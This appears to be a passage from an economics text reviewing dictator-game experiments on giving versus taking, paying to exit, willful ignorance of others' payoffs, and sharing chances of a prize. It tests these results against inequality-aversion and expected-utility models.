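If the condition held, the share of List's dictators who did nothing could not have risen when taking became possible, but it rose from 29% to 43%. With 24 dictators in one group and 46 in the other, this 14-point rise could easily be due to chance. Cox and colleagues conclude that List's data contradict convex preferences but are uninformative about rational choice in general. The fall in the share who gave, from 71% to 35%, is strong evidence against the two models, but List's data are only weak evidence against the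 idea that dictators have any fixed ranking of outcomes.

Sen himself did not think that breaking the condition was always irrational, and he gave several examples in a 1993 paper. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing, but takes an apple if there are two. Someone who wants a large slice of cake but doesn't want to take the largest picks a slice she would have left if it had been the largest. And someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea may go home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

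The cake rule matches List's results fairly closely. A dictator who wants as much as she can get without being as greedy as possible gives 50 cents in the ordinary game, neither gives nor takes when she can take $1, and takes $4.50 when she can take $5. In the same three games, the median dictator gave $1, neither gave nor took, and took $4.50. Only about 20 of the 50 dictators in the last game took the full $5, so several must have taken exactly $4.50.

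The menu also affects choices in the ultimatum game. When Maus (2024) added an extremely unfair offer to the proposers' menu, responders became more likely to accept a somewhat unfair one. Distributional models can't explain this change. Proposers also switched from a fair offer to a somewhat unfair one, but only if the fair offer was not exactly equal. Their switch is weaker evidence against such models, because they may have expected responders to become more lenient.

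### Being asked to give

A dictator may learn from the menu of choices what the experimenter expects, just as Sen's tea guest learns something about her host from what is on offer. List argues that the ordinary game puts strong pressure on the dictator to give. An authority figure hands a student some money and asks whether she would like to share it, and keeping everything is the most selfish thing she can do. If she can also take money, she can give nothing and still show that she isn't entirely selfish. List adds that people rarely send anonymous cash to strangers outside the laboratory, which would be puzzling if dictators' gifts reflected a general preference for equality.

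Bardsley considered both this explanation and the possibility that people really value an option differently depending on what else is available. He thought his data favoured the first, which would make giving in dictator games largely an artefact of the experiment.

The artefact explanation accounts for giving better than for not taking. Of the dictators who could take $1, 78% left it, although the instructions did not tell them to be kind and the recipient could not respond. A defender of the explanation can reply that people avoid the extreme options on any menu when they know an experimenter will see the results. If so, not taking is also an artefact, and the experiment measures very little of their concern for the recipient.

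### Counting money not taken as a gift

A warm glow from giving could also produce List's results if people feel that leaving money alone is a kind of gift. Suppose a dictator's utility is x + 2√g, where x is what she keeps and g is the difference between the most she could have kept and x. Her best g is always $1. In the ordinary game she gives $1. When she can take $1, she neither gives nor takes, because passing up the dollar counts as her gift. When she can take $5, she takes $4. She has no concern for the recipient's payoff, yet her choices come close to the median dictator's in all three games.

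Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014), in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, tested whether people treat not taking as giving. The dictator and recipient always had $20 between them, and the dictator could choose any division, but the experimenters varied how much each person held at the start. If leaving $5 with the recipient felt the same as handing over $5, recipients would have ended with the same amount in every version.

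Instead, recipients ended with $4.05 on average when the dictator started with all the money and $6.31 when the recipient did. The average mostly rose with the recipient's starting share. Korenok and colleagues conclude that people mind taking more than they enjoy giving, and that warm glow does not explain List's results. An aversion to taking can explain why so many of List's dictators neither gave nor took, but not why people who would have given something gave nothing once they could take.

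Choices in this experiment changed even though the possible final allocations stayed the same, so no fixed ranking of allocations can explain the averages. For this reason, Cox and colleagues regard it as a more fundamental challenge to rational choice theory than List's experiment. Their conclusion assumes that the two payoffs fully describe an option. Someone who dislikes taking would treat reaching (15, 5) by taking $15 and reaching it by giving $5 as different options, and she can rank them consistently.

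### A reference point that moves with the menu

Cox and colleagues propose that people judge how selfish a choice is against a moral reference point, which depends on the available options and on what each person starts with. In their example of dividing $10, keeping $6 and leaving the recipient $4 is generous if the recipient could have ended up with nothing. The same division is the most selfish one available if the rules guarantee the recipient at least $4.

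To make this exact, they define each person's minimal expectation as the payoff she gets when the other person gets as much as the menu allows. In List's ordinary game the dictator's is $5, since that is what she has left if she gives the maximum, and the recipient's is also $5. The chance to take $1 lowers the recipient's to $4, and the chance to take $5 lowers it to zero. If P is the pair of minimal expectations and e is the pair of starting amounts, the reference point is

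r = tP + (1 − t)e

where t lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person. Sen's condition then applies only to menus that have the same reference point. Cox and colleagues add a condition that they call moral monotonicity: if the reference point moves in one person's favour, the choice must not move against that person.

One utility function that fits these conditions is r₁ ln x + r₂ ln y, where r₁ and r₂ are the dictator's and the recipient's reference payoffs. A dictator with this function divides the $15 in the ratio r₁ to r₂. If t is 1/2, her reference point is (7.5, 5) in the ordinary game, so she chooses (9, 6) and gives $1. When she can take $1, the reference point falls to (7.5, 4.5) and she gives about 60 cents. When she can take $5, it falls to (7.5, 2.5) and she takes $1.25. The averages in List's data moved in the same direction, but further.

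Because Cox and colleagues designed the theory with List's results in mind, its fit to them doesn't test it. They therefore ran a new experiment with 306 dictators at Georgia State University, who each made two decisions about dividing $30. In two versions, the dictator started with $19 and the recipient with $11. Dictators who could only give, up to $8, kept $16.60 on average, and those who could give or take up to $8 kept $20.90. Much of that gap arises because only the second group could end with more than $19. To adjust for this, they treated everyone who took money as having wanted to keep at least $19, and still estimated that the dictators who could take kept about $2.20 more.

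The theory does not explain the behavior of List's dictators who had earned their money. They had the same starting amounts and options as the dictators who could take $5 of unearned money, so their reference points were the same and the theory predicts the same choices. But they took $1.00 on average, while the dictators with unearned money took $2.48. As with the fairness ideals, the formula needs a further term for who deserves the money.

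### Taking as an option and taking as a description

Other experiments compare two versions of the game with the same available allocations. The dictator gives from her own money in one version and takes from the recipient's in the other, which economists call a taking game. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 such experiments covering 7,262 decisions, and left out List's and Bardsley's take-option designs because those change the available allocations.

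In experiments that included both versions, dictators gave recipients 27.5% of the money in the giving game and left them 35.5% in the taking game. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which many of the studies were too small to detect. Of the 33 studies that compared the two versions, 14 found that dictators were more generous in the taking game, 3 found the opposite and 16 found no significant difference. Flage found no sign that researchers had held back unwelcome results.

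Letting dictators take lowers what recipients get, while having them take from money the recipient already holds raises it slightly. These results are compatible, though calling both "framing" makes them look contradictory. List's experiment gives the dictator new options, whereas a taking game keeps her options the same but changes the starting point. Recipients get slightly more in a taking game because people are reluctant to take what belongs to someone else.

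How much that reluctance matters depends on whether the money seems to belong to the recipient. In Flage's regression, the difference is only about 0.15 standard deviations when the money is unearned, the stakes are ordinary, and the recipient isn't a charity. The difference is nearly 0.6 standard deviations larger when somebody earned the money beforehand.

Changing only the wording of the game seems to matter even less. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) varied the description of the dictator game in three experiments, run in a laboratory and online, and found no effect on people's choices. Labels do affect behaviour in games with several active players, perhaps by changing what each player expects the others to do, but a dictator has nobody's behaviour to predict. Distributional models therefore work reasonably well as an approximation when an experimenter changes only the description of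 unearned money, but poorly when the options change.

Some people in Cox and colleagues' experiment faced both kinds of change. When the allocations stayed the same and only the starting amounts differed, dictators kept 12 cents more when giving than when taking, a difference that could be due to chance. When the starting amounts stayed the same and the experimenters removed the options to give, dictators kept 90 cents more.

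The second comparison probably overstates the effect of the menu. Cox and colleagues dropped people who gave money on the larger menu and then chose the nearest remaining allocation on the smaller one, as convex preferences imply. They did not drop people who gave on the larger menu and then kept more on the smaller one than the nearest allocation would have left them. Those people violated convexity but not Sen's condition, because their first choice was no longer available.

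## Paying to leave and choosing not to know

List's dictators could change what they gave, but they had to make a decision. Other experimenters have let dictators leave before the recipient hears of the game, or choose without finding out what the recipient will get. Someone who cares only about the two payoffs has no reason to do either.

### Leaving quietly for $9

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave students at Carnegie Mellon University a $10 dictator game at the end of an unrelated paid task. After each dictator wrote down a division, the experimenters made her an unexpected offer. She could let the division stand, and the recipient would read the instructions and learn what she had done, or she could take $9, and the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. Taking the $9 didn't end the session any sooner.

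Under either model, no dictator would choose (9, 0). In Fehr and Schmidt's model, (9, 0) is worth 9 − 9β and (10, 0) is worth 10 − 10β, which is more whenever β is below 1. Charness and Rabin's formula gives the same result with ρ in place of β. Making the loss from inequality nonlinear doesn't explain the choice either. A dictator who minded a large lead enough to prefer (9, 0) to (10, 0) would like (9, 1) even more, and she could have chosen that.

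| Version | Left after planning to give | Left after planning to keep everything | Left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 9 of 27 | 2 of 13 | 28% |
| Second study, same game | 8 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 43% |
| Second study, recipient never told of the game | 0 of 13 | 1 of 11 | 4% |

A third of the 61 dictators in the ordinary game took the $9 exit. Three of them had planned to keep everything, and they paid a dollar so that the recipient would not be told about the game. The other 17 had planned to give, and their choices were inconsistent if only payoffs matter. Someone who picks (6, 4) when she could have kept everything likes (6, 4) at least as much as (10, 0). If she then trades it for (9, 0), she must like (9, 0) at least as much as (10, 0), although it leaves her a dollar poorer and the recipient no better off. Because of these exits, recipients got about $1.54 on average instead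 of the $2.49 that dictators had first planned to give.

The last row of the table shows that dictators were paying to keep the recipient from knowing about the game. In that version the experimenters added any gift to the recipient's pay for the earlier task, with a note thanking her for her time, and the dictator knew this before she chose. Dana, Cain and Dawes designed it to test three other explanations. Dictators may have felt that leaving freed them from responsibility, or liked having nothing to decide, or taken the offer just because the experimenters had made it. All three apply equally when the recipient won't find out about the game either way, yet only 1 dictator in 24 left.

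Dana, Cain and Dawes suggest that many dictators give what they think the recipient expects. Let g be the gift, E the gift she thinks the recipient expects, and k how much she minds falling short:

U = 10 − g − k · |E − g|

If E is $5, a dictator with k above 1 gives $5 and has a utility of 5. One with k below 1 gives nothing and has a utility of 10 − 5k. Either type gets a utility of 9 by leaving, because the recipient doesn't know about the game and so expects nothing. So anyone with k above 0.2 leaves, including those with k between 0.2 and 1, who would otherwise have kept all $10.

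Taken alone, this formula implies that everyone who gives would rather leave, but 26 of the 43 givers stayed. A dictator who keeps (5, 5) when she could have (9, 0) needs a β of at least 4/9, so some people seem to have the strong concern for the recipient that the models describe. The formula also implies that nobody gives to a recipient who expects nothing, but 13 of 24 dictators gave to such recipients, and the average gift across all 24 was $1.79. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) likewise compared an ordinary game with one whose recipients did not know they were in an experiment. They concluded that people who still give in the second game act from their own motives and not from outside pressure.

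### Who enters when entry is optional

Dana, Cain and Dawes surprised people who were already in the game with the choice to leave. In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let people decide beforehand whether to play. About three quarters of participants shared when they had to play a dictator game, but fewer than a third did when they could opt out and keep the same sum.

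Opting out was free, so a selfish person has no reason to prefer either option. But anyone who would share because she prefers the resulting allocation should want to play. Lazear and colleagues therefore distinguish willing sharers from reluctant sharers, who share if they are in the game but avoid it if they can. The ordinary dictator game can't separate the two groups, so a β estimated from it doesn't distinguish them.

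The experimenters also increased the sum for those who agreed to play, which mostly brought back the people who shared least. Someone who feels she must give away $1 needs only an $11 pot to match the $10 she could have had by staying out, while someone who feels she must give half needs $20. A subsidy meant to encourage sharing can therefore attract mainly the least generous players.

### Avoiding requests for charity

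Most people face this choice outside the laboratory when a charity asks them for money. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) sent fund-raisers from door to door near Chicago. Some households got a flyer on the doorknob a day ahead with the time of the visit. Households that enjoy giving can then make sure somebody is at home, while those that give only because they dislike refusing can arrange to be out.

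The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by between 9% and 25%. When it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, mostly in donations below $10. People might avoid a stranger at the door only because they value their time, so DellaVigna and colleagues used a second experiment with doorstep surveys to help separate the value of people's time from the cost of saying no. They estimated the cost of refusing at $3.80 for a local charity and $1.40 for one from another state. They calculated that the campaigns left the average household approached worse off, even after counting the pleasure of those who liked to give.

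Reluctant giving explains only part of this result. Larger donations mostly persisted when the box was offered, as one would expect if they came from people who wanted to help.

*Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) studied shoppers at a supermarket with two main entrances. Salvation Army bell ringers stood at one entrance or both, and either kept silent or said "please give". Covering both entrances raised the number of donors and the amount they gave. Asking aloud raised giving a great deal, but it also sent many shoppers to the other door when no bell ringer stood there. Andreoni and colleagues think shoppers avoid a direct request because they know it will stir their sympathy and make them give. On this account, the shoppers who avoid the request aren't callous and may even be easily moved.

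Neither the flyer nor the words "please give" changes what a dollar does for the charity, so a distributional model doesn't account for their effects. The effort of walking to a bell ringer would explain why some willing givers don't seek out a collection, but not why people go out of their way to avoid one.

A telephone experiment that Dana, Cain and Dawes describe shows the same pattern. In Samuel Gaertner's 1973 study, a caller whose accent suggested that he was African American phoned white Americans, said he had dialled a wrong number with his last coin, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

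### Hidden payoffs

People can also stay in the game and avoid learning what their choice does. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between (6, 1) and (5, 5), and 74% chose (5, 5). In a second version, the dictators knew they would get $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but a coin toss had decided which of two tables set the recipient's payoff. They could click a button to find out for free.

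| Option | Conflicting table | Aligned table |
|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1) | (6, 5) |
| B | (5, 5) | (5, 1) |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator who sees the conflicting table compares 5 with 6 − 5β, so she picks (5, 5) if β is above 0.2. If she sees the aligned table she takes (6, 5), which is worth 6 − β, whatever her β. A dictator who doesn't look gets

½(6 − 5β) + ½(6 − β) = 6 − 3β

from option A and 5 − 2β from option B, so she takes A for any β below 1. If she looks and has β above 0.2, she expects

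½ · 5 + ½(6 − β) = 5.5 − β/2

which is better than staying ignorant by (5β − 1)/2. That is positive for every β above 0.2, and comes to a full dollar if β is 0.6. Charness and Rabin's ρ gives the same figures. Everyone who picks (5, 5) when informed should therefore click the button, and only people who would take the $6 regardless have no reason to.

Yet 44% of the dictators did not click. Among those with the conflicting table, only 37% chose (5, 5), half the share in the first version. In this group, three quarters of those who looked chose (5, 5), and everyone who didn't look took the $6.

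A click takes little effort, but someone with β = 0.21 gains only 2.5 cents from it. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed the difference in effort by having dictators open one of two folders, marked to reveal or not to reveal the other's payoffs. Both choices took the same action and time, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Of the dictators, 53% chose not to know, and the share choosing (5, 5) fell from 78% (7 of 9 people) to 22% (2 of 9). These samples are small, and the difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. The folders do rule out the explanation that dictators were merely avoiding a click.

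### Sharing the decision

Dana, Weber and Kuang ran two further versions in which dictators knew every payoff but responsibility for the outcome was less clear. In one, two dictators decided together for one recipient. If both chose the selfish option, they got $6 each and the recipient got $1. Otherwise all three got $5. In the other, the computer chose at random for dictators who were too slow, and the recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. The last column of the table gives the share that Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would produce.

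| Version | Dictators | Chose fairly | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs known | 19 | 74% | 70% |
| Recipient's payoffs hidden (conflicting table) | 16 | 37% | 70% |
| Two dictators | 20 | 35% | 40% |
| Computer may decide | 22 | 45% | 70% |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts most of the fall in fair choices in the version with two dictators, although economists usually cite that version as evidence against distributional models because each dictator could secure the fair result alone. The formula averages over the other people in the group, and the second dictator has as much as the first, so being $5 ahead of the recipient lowers a dictator's utility by only 2.5β instead of 5β. She then chooses the fair option only if her β is above 0.4. Charness and Rabin's model does not average in this way. With δ = 0.5, it predicts that a person chooses fairly if λ is above 0.22 when she decides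 alone and above 0.25 when there are two dictators, so the share of fair choices should hardly have changed.

The version in which a computer chooses if the dictator runs out of time is harder for both models to explain. The computer picks (6, 1) or (5, 5) with equal probability. In either model, the value of that gamble is midway between the values of the two options, so no dictator gains by waiting. Yet seven of the 29 dictators ran out of time, though perhaps not on purpose. Those who answered in time chose the selfish option twice as often as dictators in the version without the computer, presumably because the recipient might blame the computer.

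An excuse of this kind doesn't always affect how people behave. When Joël van der Weele and three colleagues (2014) gave one to people who were responding to another player's earlier move, it did not change how often they returned a kindness. People may feel they owe something to someone who has trusted them, even with an excuse not to repay it.

### Self-image and its rivals

Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people who choose (5, 5) do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The self-image account is about how they appear to themselves. Suppose a dictator would feel as bad about knowingly taking (6, 1) as about losing $2. If she looks, she ends with $5 or $6, or $5.50 on average, because she will choose (5, 5) if the tables conflict. If she doesn't look, she gets $6 for certain but may feel bad about not having looked. She stays ignorant if that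 feeling is less unpleasant to her than losing 50 cents.

The account must also explain why ignorance reduces guilt so much. Someone who chooses not to know still knows that there is an even chance of doing the harm, so a strict conscience would make her feel guilt equivalent to losing $1. Economists who have modelled the problem assume that people judge their own character by their actions, as an observer would. Knowingly leaving someone with $1 is strong evidence of selfishness. Failing to press the button that reveals the payoffs is weak evidence, because people who mean no harm also fail to press it. Experiments designed to test this model found that many people looked at the other person's payoffs after making an ethical decision but not before, and that some paid to remain ignorant. Boredom or indifference would not explain either result.

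Self-image explains why dictators avoid learning hidden payoffs better than it explains why they leave quietly. If dictators left to protect their opinion of themselves, they should also have wanted to leave when the recipient would never know about the game, but almost none did. Dictators seem to leave because of what the recipient will think. That concern could also matter when payoffs are hidden, since even in Larson and Capra's experiment a recipient who got $1 could not tell whether the dictator had known.

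Self-image has two main rivals as an explanation. The first is that some dictators are selfish in any case. A person with β below 0.2 takes the $6 whether or not she looks, and may skip the information because it is useless to her or because she would rather not see it. Since her choice is the same either way, people like her can't account for the fall in fair choices. The second is that some dictators may not have been paying attention. They could be as fair-minded as anyone and still take the $6, because option A is the better choice for anyone who doesn't know the recipient's payoffs. This explanation is the most helpful to defenders of the models, who can then attribute the result to carelessness and keep the models' account of preferences.

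### How many people look away

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combines 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. It finds that 40% of people avoided the information and that being able to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the 37-point fall in the original experiment. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article on the same analysis, reports a generous share of 55% when everyone knows the consequences and 39% when people can avoid knowing. Of those who asked for the information, 36% still took the higher payoff.

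These figures allow a rough estimate of who stays ignorant. Nearly all the generous choices came from the 60% who looked. If those people would have chosen the same way when told the payoffs, the 16-point drop in generous choices must come from the 40% who didn't look. So about four in ten of that group would have been generous if informed, and the rest would have taken the money anyway. The selfish people, who didn't need ignorance as an excuse, are probably the larger group, but the people whose behaviour the models get wrong still make up about a sixth of all participants.

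Vu and colleagues also tested for inattention. People who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people the experimenters had informed. The two groups should have been equally generous if everyone who failed to look had done so by accident. But careless people may also care less about others, so the gap doesn't rule out carelessness. The gap is also smaller than the distributional models imply. If all of the 55% who are generous when informed had looked, more than nine in ten of those who looked would have been generous, but only 64% were.

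Recent replications have had mixed results. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), a preregistered research plan, reports its researchers' first attempt, with 116 pairs recruited online. Choices were more selfish when payoffs were hidden, but the difference could have been chance. The plan also describes an earlier study by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls in which the recipient was a charity. In that study, 78% of dictators looked at the hidden payoffs, and the chance to stay ignorant made no significant difference. In the researchers' own pilots, changes to the wording and screen layout moved the share who stayed ignorant from almost nobody to a majority. Fewer people avoid information when they must actively choose to do so. Grossman and Hua (2025) review nearly two decades of this work in *Willful ignorance in social decisions* and call the effect robust, but they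 add that its size is inconsistent across and even within studies, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the motives. Over about ten days, 878 people recruited online made three kinds of decision, each once with all payoffs visible and once with some hidden. Only the first kind involved their own money.

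| Decision | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when payoffs were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff against a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Equal payoffs against a larger total, for two charities | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| One option better for one charity and the same for the other | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People dividing money between two charities don't need an excuse for selfishness, yet they stayed ignorant almost as often and their choices shifted just as much. Some people may dislike making trade-offs and stay ignorant to avoid them, as tho Pesch and colleagues suggest. The third kind of decision involved no trade-off, so people most likely stayed ignorant there because they weren't paying attention.

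Because the same people made every decision, the researchers could sort them by their pattern of choices. About 17% gave to the charity when they could see its payoffs but chose the selfish option when they could avoid seeing them, which is close to the sixth implied by the meta-analysis. People who closely fitted the self-image account avoided information only in the decision where their own money was at stake, and were generous when informed. But they made only 21% of the choices to stay ignorant in that decision. A third came from people who avoided information in all three decisions, and 19% from people who avoided it whenever there was a trade-off.

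That 21% is probably too low. The sorting assigns each person one motive, but someone who is inattentive when choosing between two charities may still welcome an excuse when her own money is involved. People also looked more often in the later sessions, and those who dropped out were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed. Inattention might be compatible with stable weights on payoffs, but a dislike of trade-offs isn't, because a person with fixed values of δ and λ has no reason to avoid seeing a trade-off and can choose better if she sees it.

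## Sharing a chance of a prize

In the experiments on hidden payoffs, a coin toss had already determined what the recipient could get. Other experiments have let dictators give away part of their chance of winning a prize. For example, an experimenter might pay $10 to either the dictator or the recipient. The dictator can't split the money, but she can give the recipient a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of winning it.

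### What the models predict

Fehr and Schmidt, like Charness and Rabin, defined their utility functions for payoffs that are certain. Economists usually extend such functions to lotteries by using expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Fehr and Schmidt's discussion implies this method, and Charness and Rabin suggest it.

Let the prize be worth 1 and let p be the other person's chance of winning it. The dictator ends at (1, 0) with probability 1 − p and at (0, 1) with probability p. In Fehr and Schmidt's model these outcomes are worth 1 − β and −α, so her expected utility is

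(1 − p)(1 − β) − pα = (1 − β) − p(1 + α − β)

Because β is below 1, her expected utility falls as p, the other person's chance of the prize, rises, so she keeps the whole chance for herself. Giving each person an even chance is worth (1 − α − β)/2 to her, which is negative if α + β is above 1. This is true of 40% of the population Fehr and Schmidt assume, who would therefore rather see the prize destroyed than toss a coin for it.

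In Charness and Rabin's model, (1, 0) has utility 1 − ρ and (0, 1) has utility σ, so expected utility is again a straight line in p. The dictator gives nothing if ρ + σ is below 1 and the entire chance if it is above 1. In the many-person version, the difference in utility between the two outcomes is 1 − λ, so anyone who puts any extra weight on her own payoff keeps the entire chance. If the other person's prize were three times as large as hers, someone with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25 would hand over the whole chance rather than share it.

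A curved utility function can explain intermediate gifts of cash, but it doesn't help explain why people would share a chance of a prize. Expected utility is linear in the probability p whatever the two outcomes are worth, so the best p is 0 or 1 unless the person is exactly indifferent between winning the prize and losing it to a stranger.

### People share chances anyway

*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) describes a test in which Philipp Kircher, Sandra Ludwig and Alvaro Sandroni asked 60 people to take one euro, donate it to the Red Cross, or let an even lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery, far too many for all of them to have been exactly indifferent between keeping the euro and donating it.

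*‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk* (Krawczyk and Le Lec, 2010) reported a fuller test in Amsterdam with 128 people, mostly undergraduates. Each dictator divided 10 tokens between herself and a recipient in three kinds of game. In the ordinary game, each token paid a tenth of the prize in cash. In the game with separate draws, each token gave a 10% chance of the prize, and both people, one or neither could win. In the game with a single winner, one roll of a ten-sided die decided who got the prize.

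About half of the dictators were completely selfish. Another 35 gave something in at least one ordinary game. When the prize was €20 for either person, those 35 gave an average of 2.43 tokens in the ordinary game, 1.98 with separate draws and 1.34 with a single winner. The first average is probably a little too high for a fair comparison, because the researchers selected these 35 for having given in ordinary games. This selection doesn't affect the gap between the two lottery games.

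Economists distinguish ex ante fairness, which compares what each person can expect before the draw, from ex post fairness, which compares what each person has after it. A dictator who cares only about outcomes gives nothing when there can be only one winner, since either result is as unequal as possible. A dictator who cares only about chances gives the same number of tokens in both lottery games. On average, people did neither. When Krawczyk and Le Lec classified the 35 givers individually, using lenient rules, 32% fitted only a concern for chances, 15% fitted only a concern for outcomes, 25% fitted both and 28% fitted neither.

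The recipients in this experiment learned what their dictator had chosen in the round that counted. A dictator could therefore have passed a token or two to look decent, whatever the tokens represented.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), in *Dictating the Risk*, removed that motive. Their 76 dictators at the University of Maryland each divided 100 tokens in several tasks, and recipients learned only their own final payment, not the task or the choice behind it. In five of the tasks, each token given up cost the dictator an average of 10 cents and brought the recipient the same average amount. The table compares the results of those five tasks with what Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would give if people applied the formula to outcomes.

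| Dictator's tokens | Recipient's tokens | Gave something | Average given | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Cash | 50% | 21.1 | 20 |
| Cash | 1% chance each of $10 | 51% | 15.6 | 2 |
| Cash | 2% chance each of $5 | 61% | 15.4 | 20 |
| Chances of $10, separate draws | Chances of $10, separate draws | 46% | 16.3 | 2 |
| Chances of $10, single winner | Chances of $10, single winner | 43% | 18.2 | 0 |

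The predictions of 2 arise because giving a chance can leave the dictator behind. With separate draws and a prize of 1, her expected utility is

(1 − p) − β(1 − p)² − αp²

The last two terms cover the cases in which only one person wins. If β is above 0.5, her best choice is p = (2β − 1)/(2(α + β)), which is only about 6% when α = 1 and β = 0.6. The same formula applies when she keeps cash and the recipient has a chance of winning $10.

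If the same population applied the formula to average payoffs instead, 40% would give 50 tokens in each of these five tasks, for an average of 20. That is much closer to what people did, especially in the game with a single winner, where 33 of the 76 dictators gave up some of their own chance even though the recipient could never find out. Recipients were more pessimistic, and 58% expected nothing in that task.

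In a sixth task, the dictator couldn't change either person's average payoff and decided only how to divide the risk between them. At one extreme she got $5 for certain while the recipient got either nothing or $10, and at the other their positions were reversed. In the middle, both had an even chance of $2.50 or $7.50. People who had given more cash in the ordinary game chose points closer to the middle. A concern for equality therefore seems to extend to risk.

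### Do outcomes matter as well?

Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both chances and outcomes, because dictators gave less when only the recipient faced a risk. In a comment also called *Dictating the Risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) accept that outcomes probably matter but argue that this experiment is weak evidence that they do. Gifts in the two tasks where both people held chances didn't differ significantly from gifts of cash. Where only the recipient faced a risk, dictators may have given less because they thought a 1% chance of $10 was worth less than 10 cents to the recipient, so their gifts did less good.

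The lottery also let dictators hide their choices. A recipient who got nothing might have been unlucky, whereas a recipient paid in cash could usually work out what the dictator had chosen. In the $5 lottery, giving 50 tokens guaranteed an even split, just as it did with cash, but 9 dictators gave 50 tokens in the lottery, compared with 17 in the cash game.

The drop in the $5 lottery doesn't support Fehr and Schmidt's model, because the model predicts the same gifts there as in the cash game. The Amsterdam experiment is better evidence that outcomes matter. Dictators there shared less when only one person could win than when the draws were separate, although the recipient learned the choice in both games. The dictators in Maryland shared chances without an audience, so each experiment makes up for the other's main weakness.

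### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists argued about fair lotteries long before these experiments. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that this ignores the fairness of a lottery. Suppose a planner can give a prize to Ann or to Bob and cares equally about both. The sum of utilities is the same whether Ann gets the prize, Bob gets it, or a coin toss decides. Yet tossing a coin seems better than giving the prize to Ann, because it gives Bob a chance.

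Harsanyi replied that the axioms apply to social decisions as well as private ones, and that using lotteries for fairness would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. A related difficulty appears in Mark Machina's version of the story, in which a mother has one treat for two children and prefers tossing a coin to choosing between them. Once the older child has won the toss, the mother can hand over the treat or toss again, and if she always prefers a toss to handing it over, she will never stop tossing.

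She can answer that the younger child has already had a fair chance. This is sensible, but it makes her choice depend on what could have happened as well as on who gets the treat. A defender of expected utility can accept this by counting "the older child gets it after a fair toss" and "the older child gets it because I said so" as different outcomes. That keeps the axioms but abandons the distributional models, in which (1, 0) has the same utility however it came about.

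Diamond's planner has nothing at stake, but a dictator who shares her chance risks losing a prize she wants. Harsanyi's reply also concerns how a planner ought to choose, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't help a model meant to describe what dictators do.

### The conflict with the independence axiom

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that the problem isn't specific to any one utility function. Expected utility depends on the independence axiom, which in its coin-toss form requires that a person who likes A at least as much as B also likes a toss between C and A at least as much as a toss between C and B, whatever C is.

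Their example shows how a concern for fair chances can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a person likes getting $8 while another person gets $5 at least as much as both getting $7. She then learns that a coin toss may instead give her $1,000 and the other person nothing. Because the toss already favours her so heavily, she prefers that both get $7 if the coin lands the other way. Her preference seems reasonable, but it violates the axiom because both lotteries include the same chance of the $1,000 outcome. The models of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, Charness and Rabin, Cox and Sadiraj, and Andreoni and Miller all rule out such a preference when researchers extend them to lotteries using expected utility.

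An alternative is to put each person's expected payoff into the utility function. An even chance of a prize of 1 for each person then counts as (0.5, 0.5), and a dictator with β above 0.5 shares the chance equally, just as she would share cash. But this version treats a coin toss in which both people win or both lose the same as one in which one wins and the other loses, though many people would prefer to win or lose together.

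Fudenberg and Levine also prove that if a person wants fair outcomes, her attitude to a gamble of her own depends on how it is connected to other people's luck. Suppose the other person wins if a coin lands heads, and I would rather win on heads too, so that we share the same fate. If my attitude to my own lottery didn't depend on when the other person wins, I would still want to win on heads when the other person wins on tails. We would then have opposite fates, which contradicts my original preference unless I care about heads for its own sake.

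### Saito's combined model

Fudenberg and Levine suggest taking a weighted average of the two ways of extending Fehr and Schmidt's function. Saito independently worked out the axioms that lead to this formula. If η is the weight on fair chances, between 0 and 1, the value of a lottery is

V = η · U(average payoffs) + (1 − η) · (average of U over the outcomes)

If η is 0, this is expected utility, and if η is 1, only the expected payoffs matter. If η is above 0, an inequality-averse person violates the independence axiom, as anyone who cares about fair chances must.

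Saito illustrates the conflict with two brothers who love football, one of whom finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He can go secretly and feel guilty, or toss a coin for it and feel envious if he loses. In the formula, with α above β, he offers an even toss if

η ≥ (1 + α − β)/(α + β)

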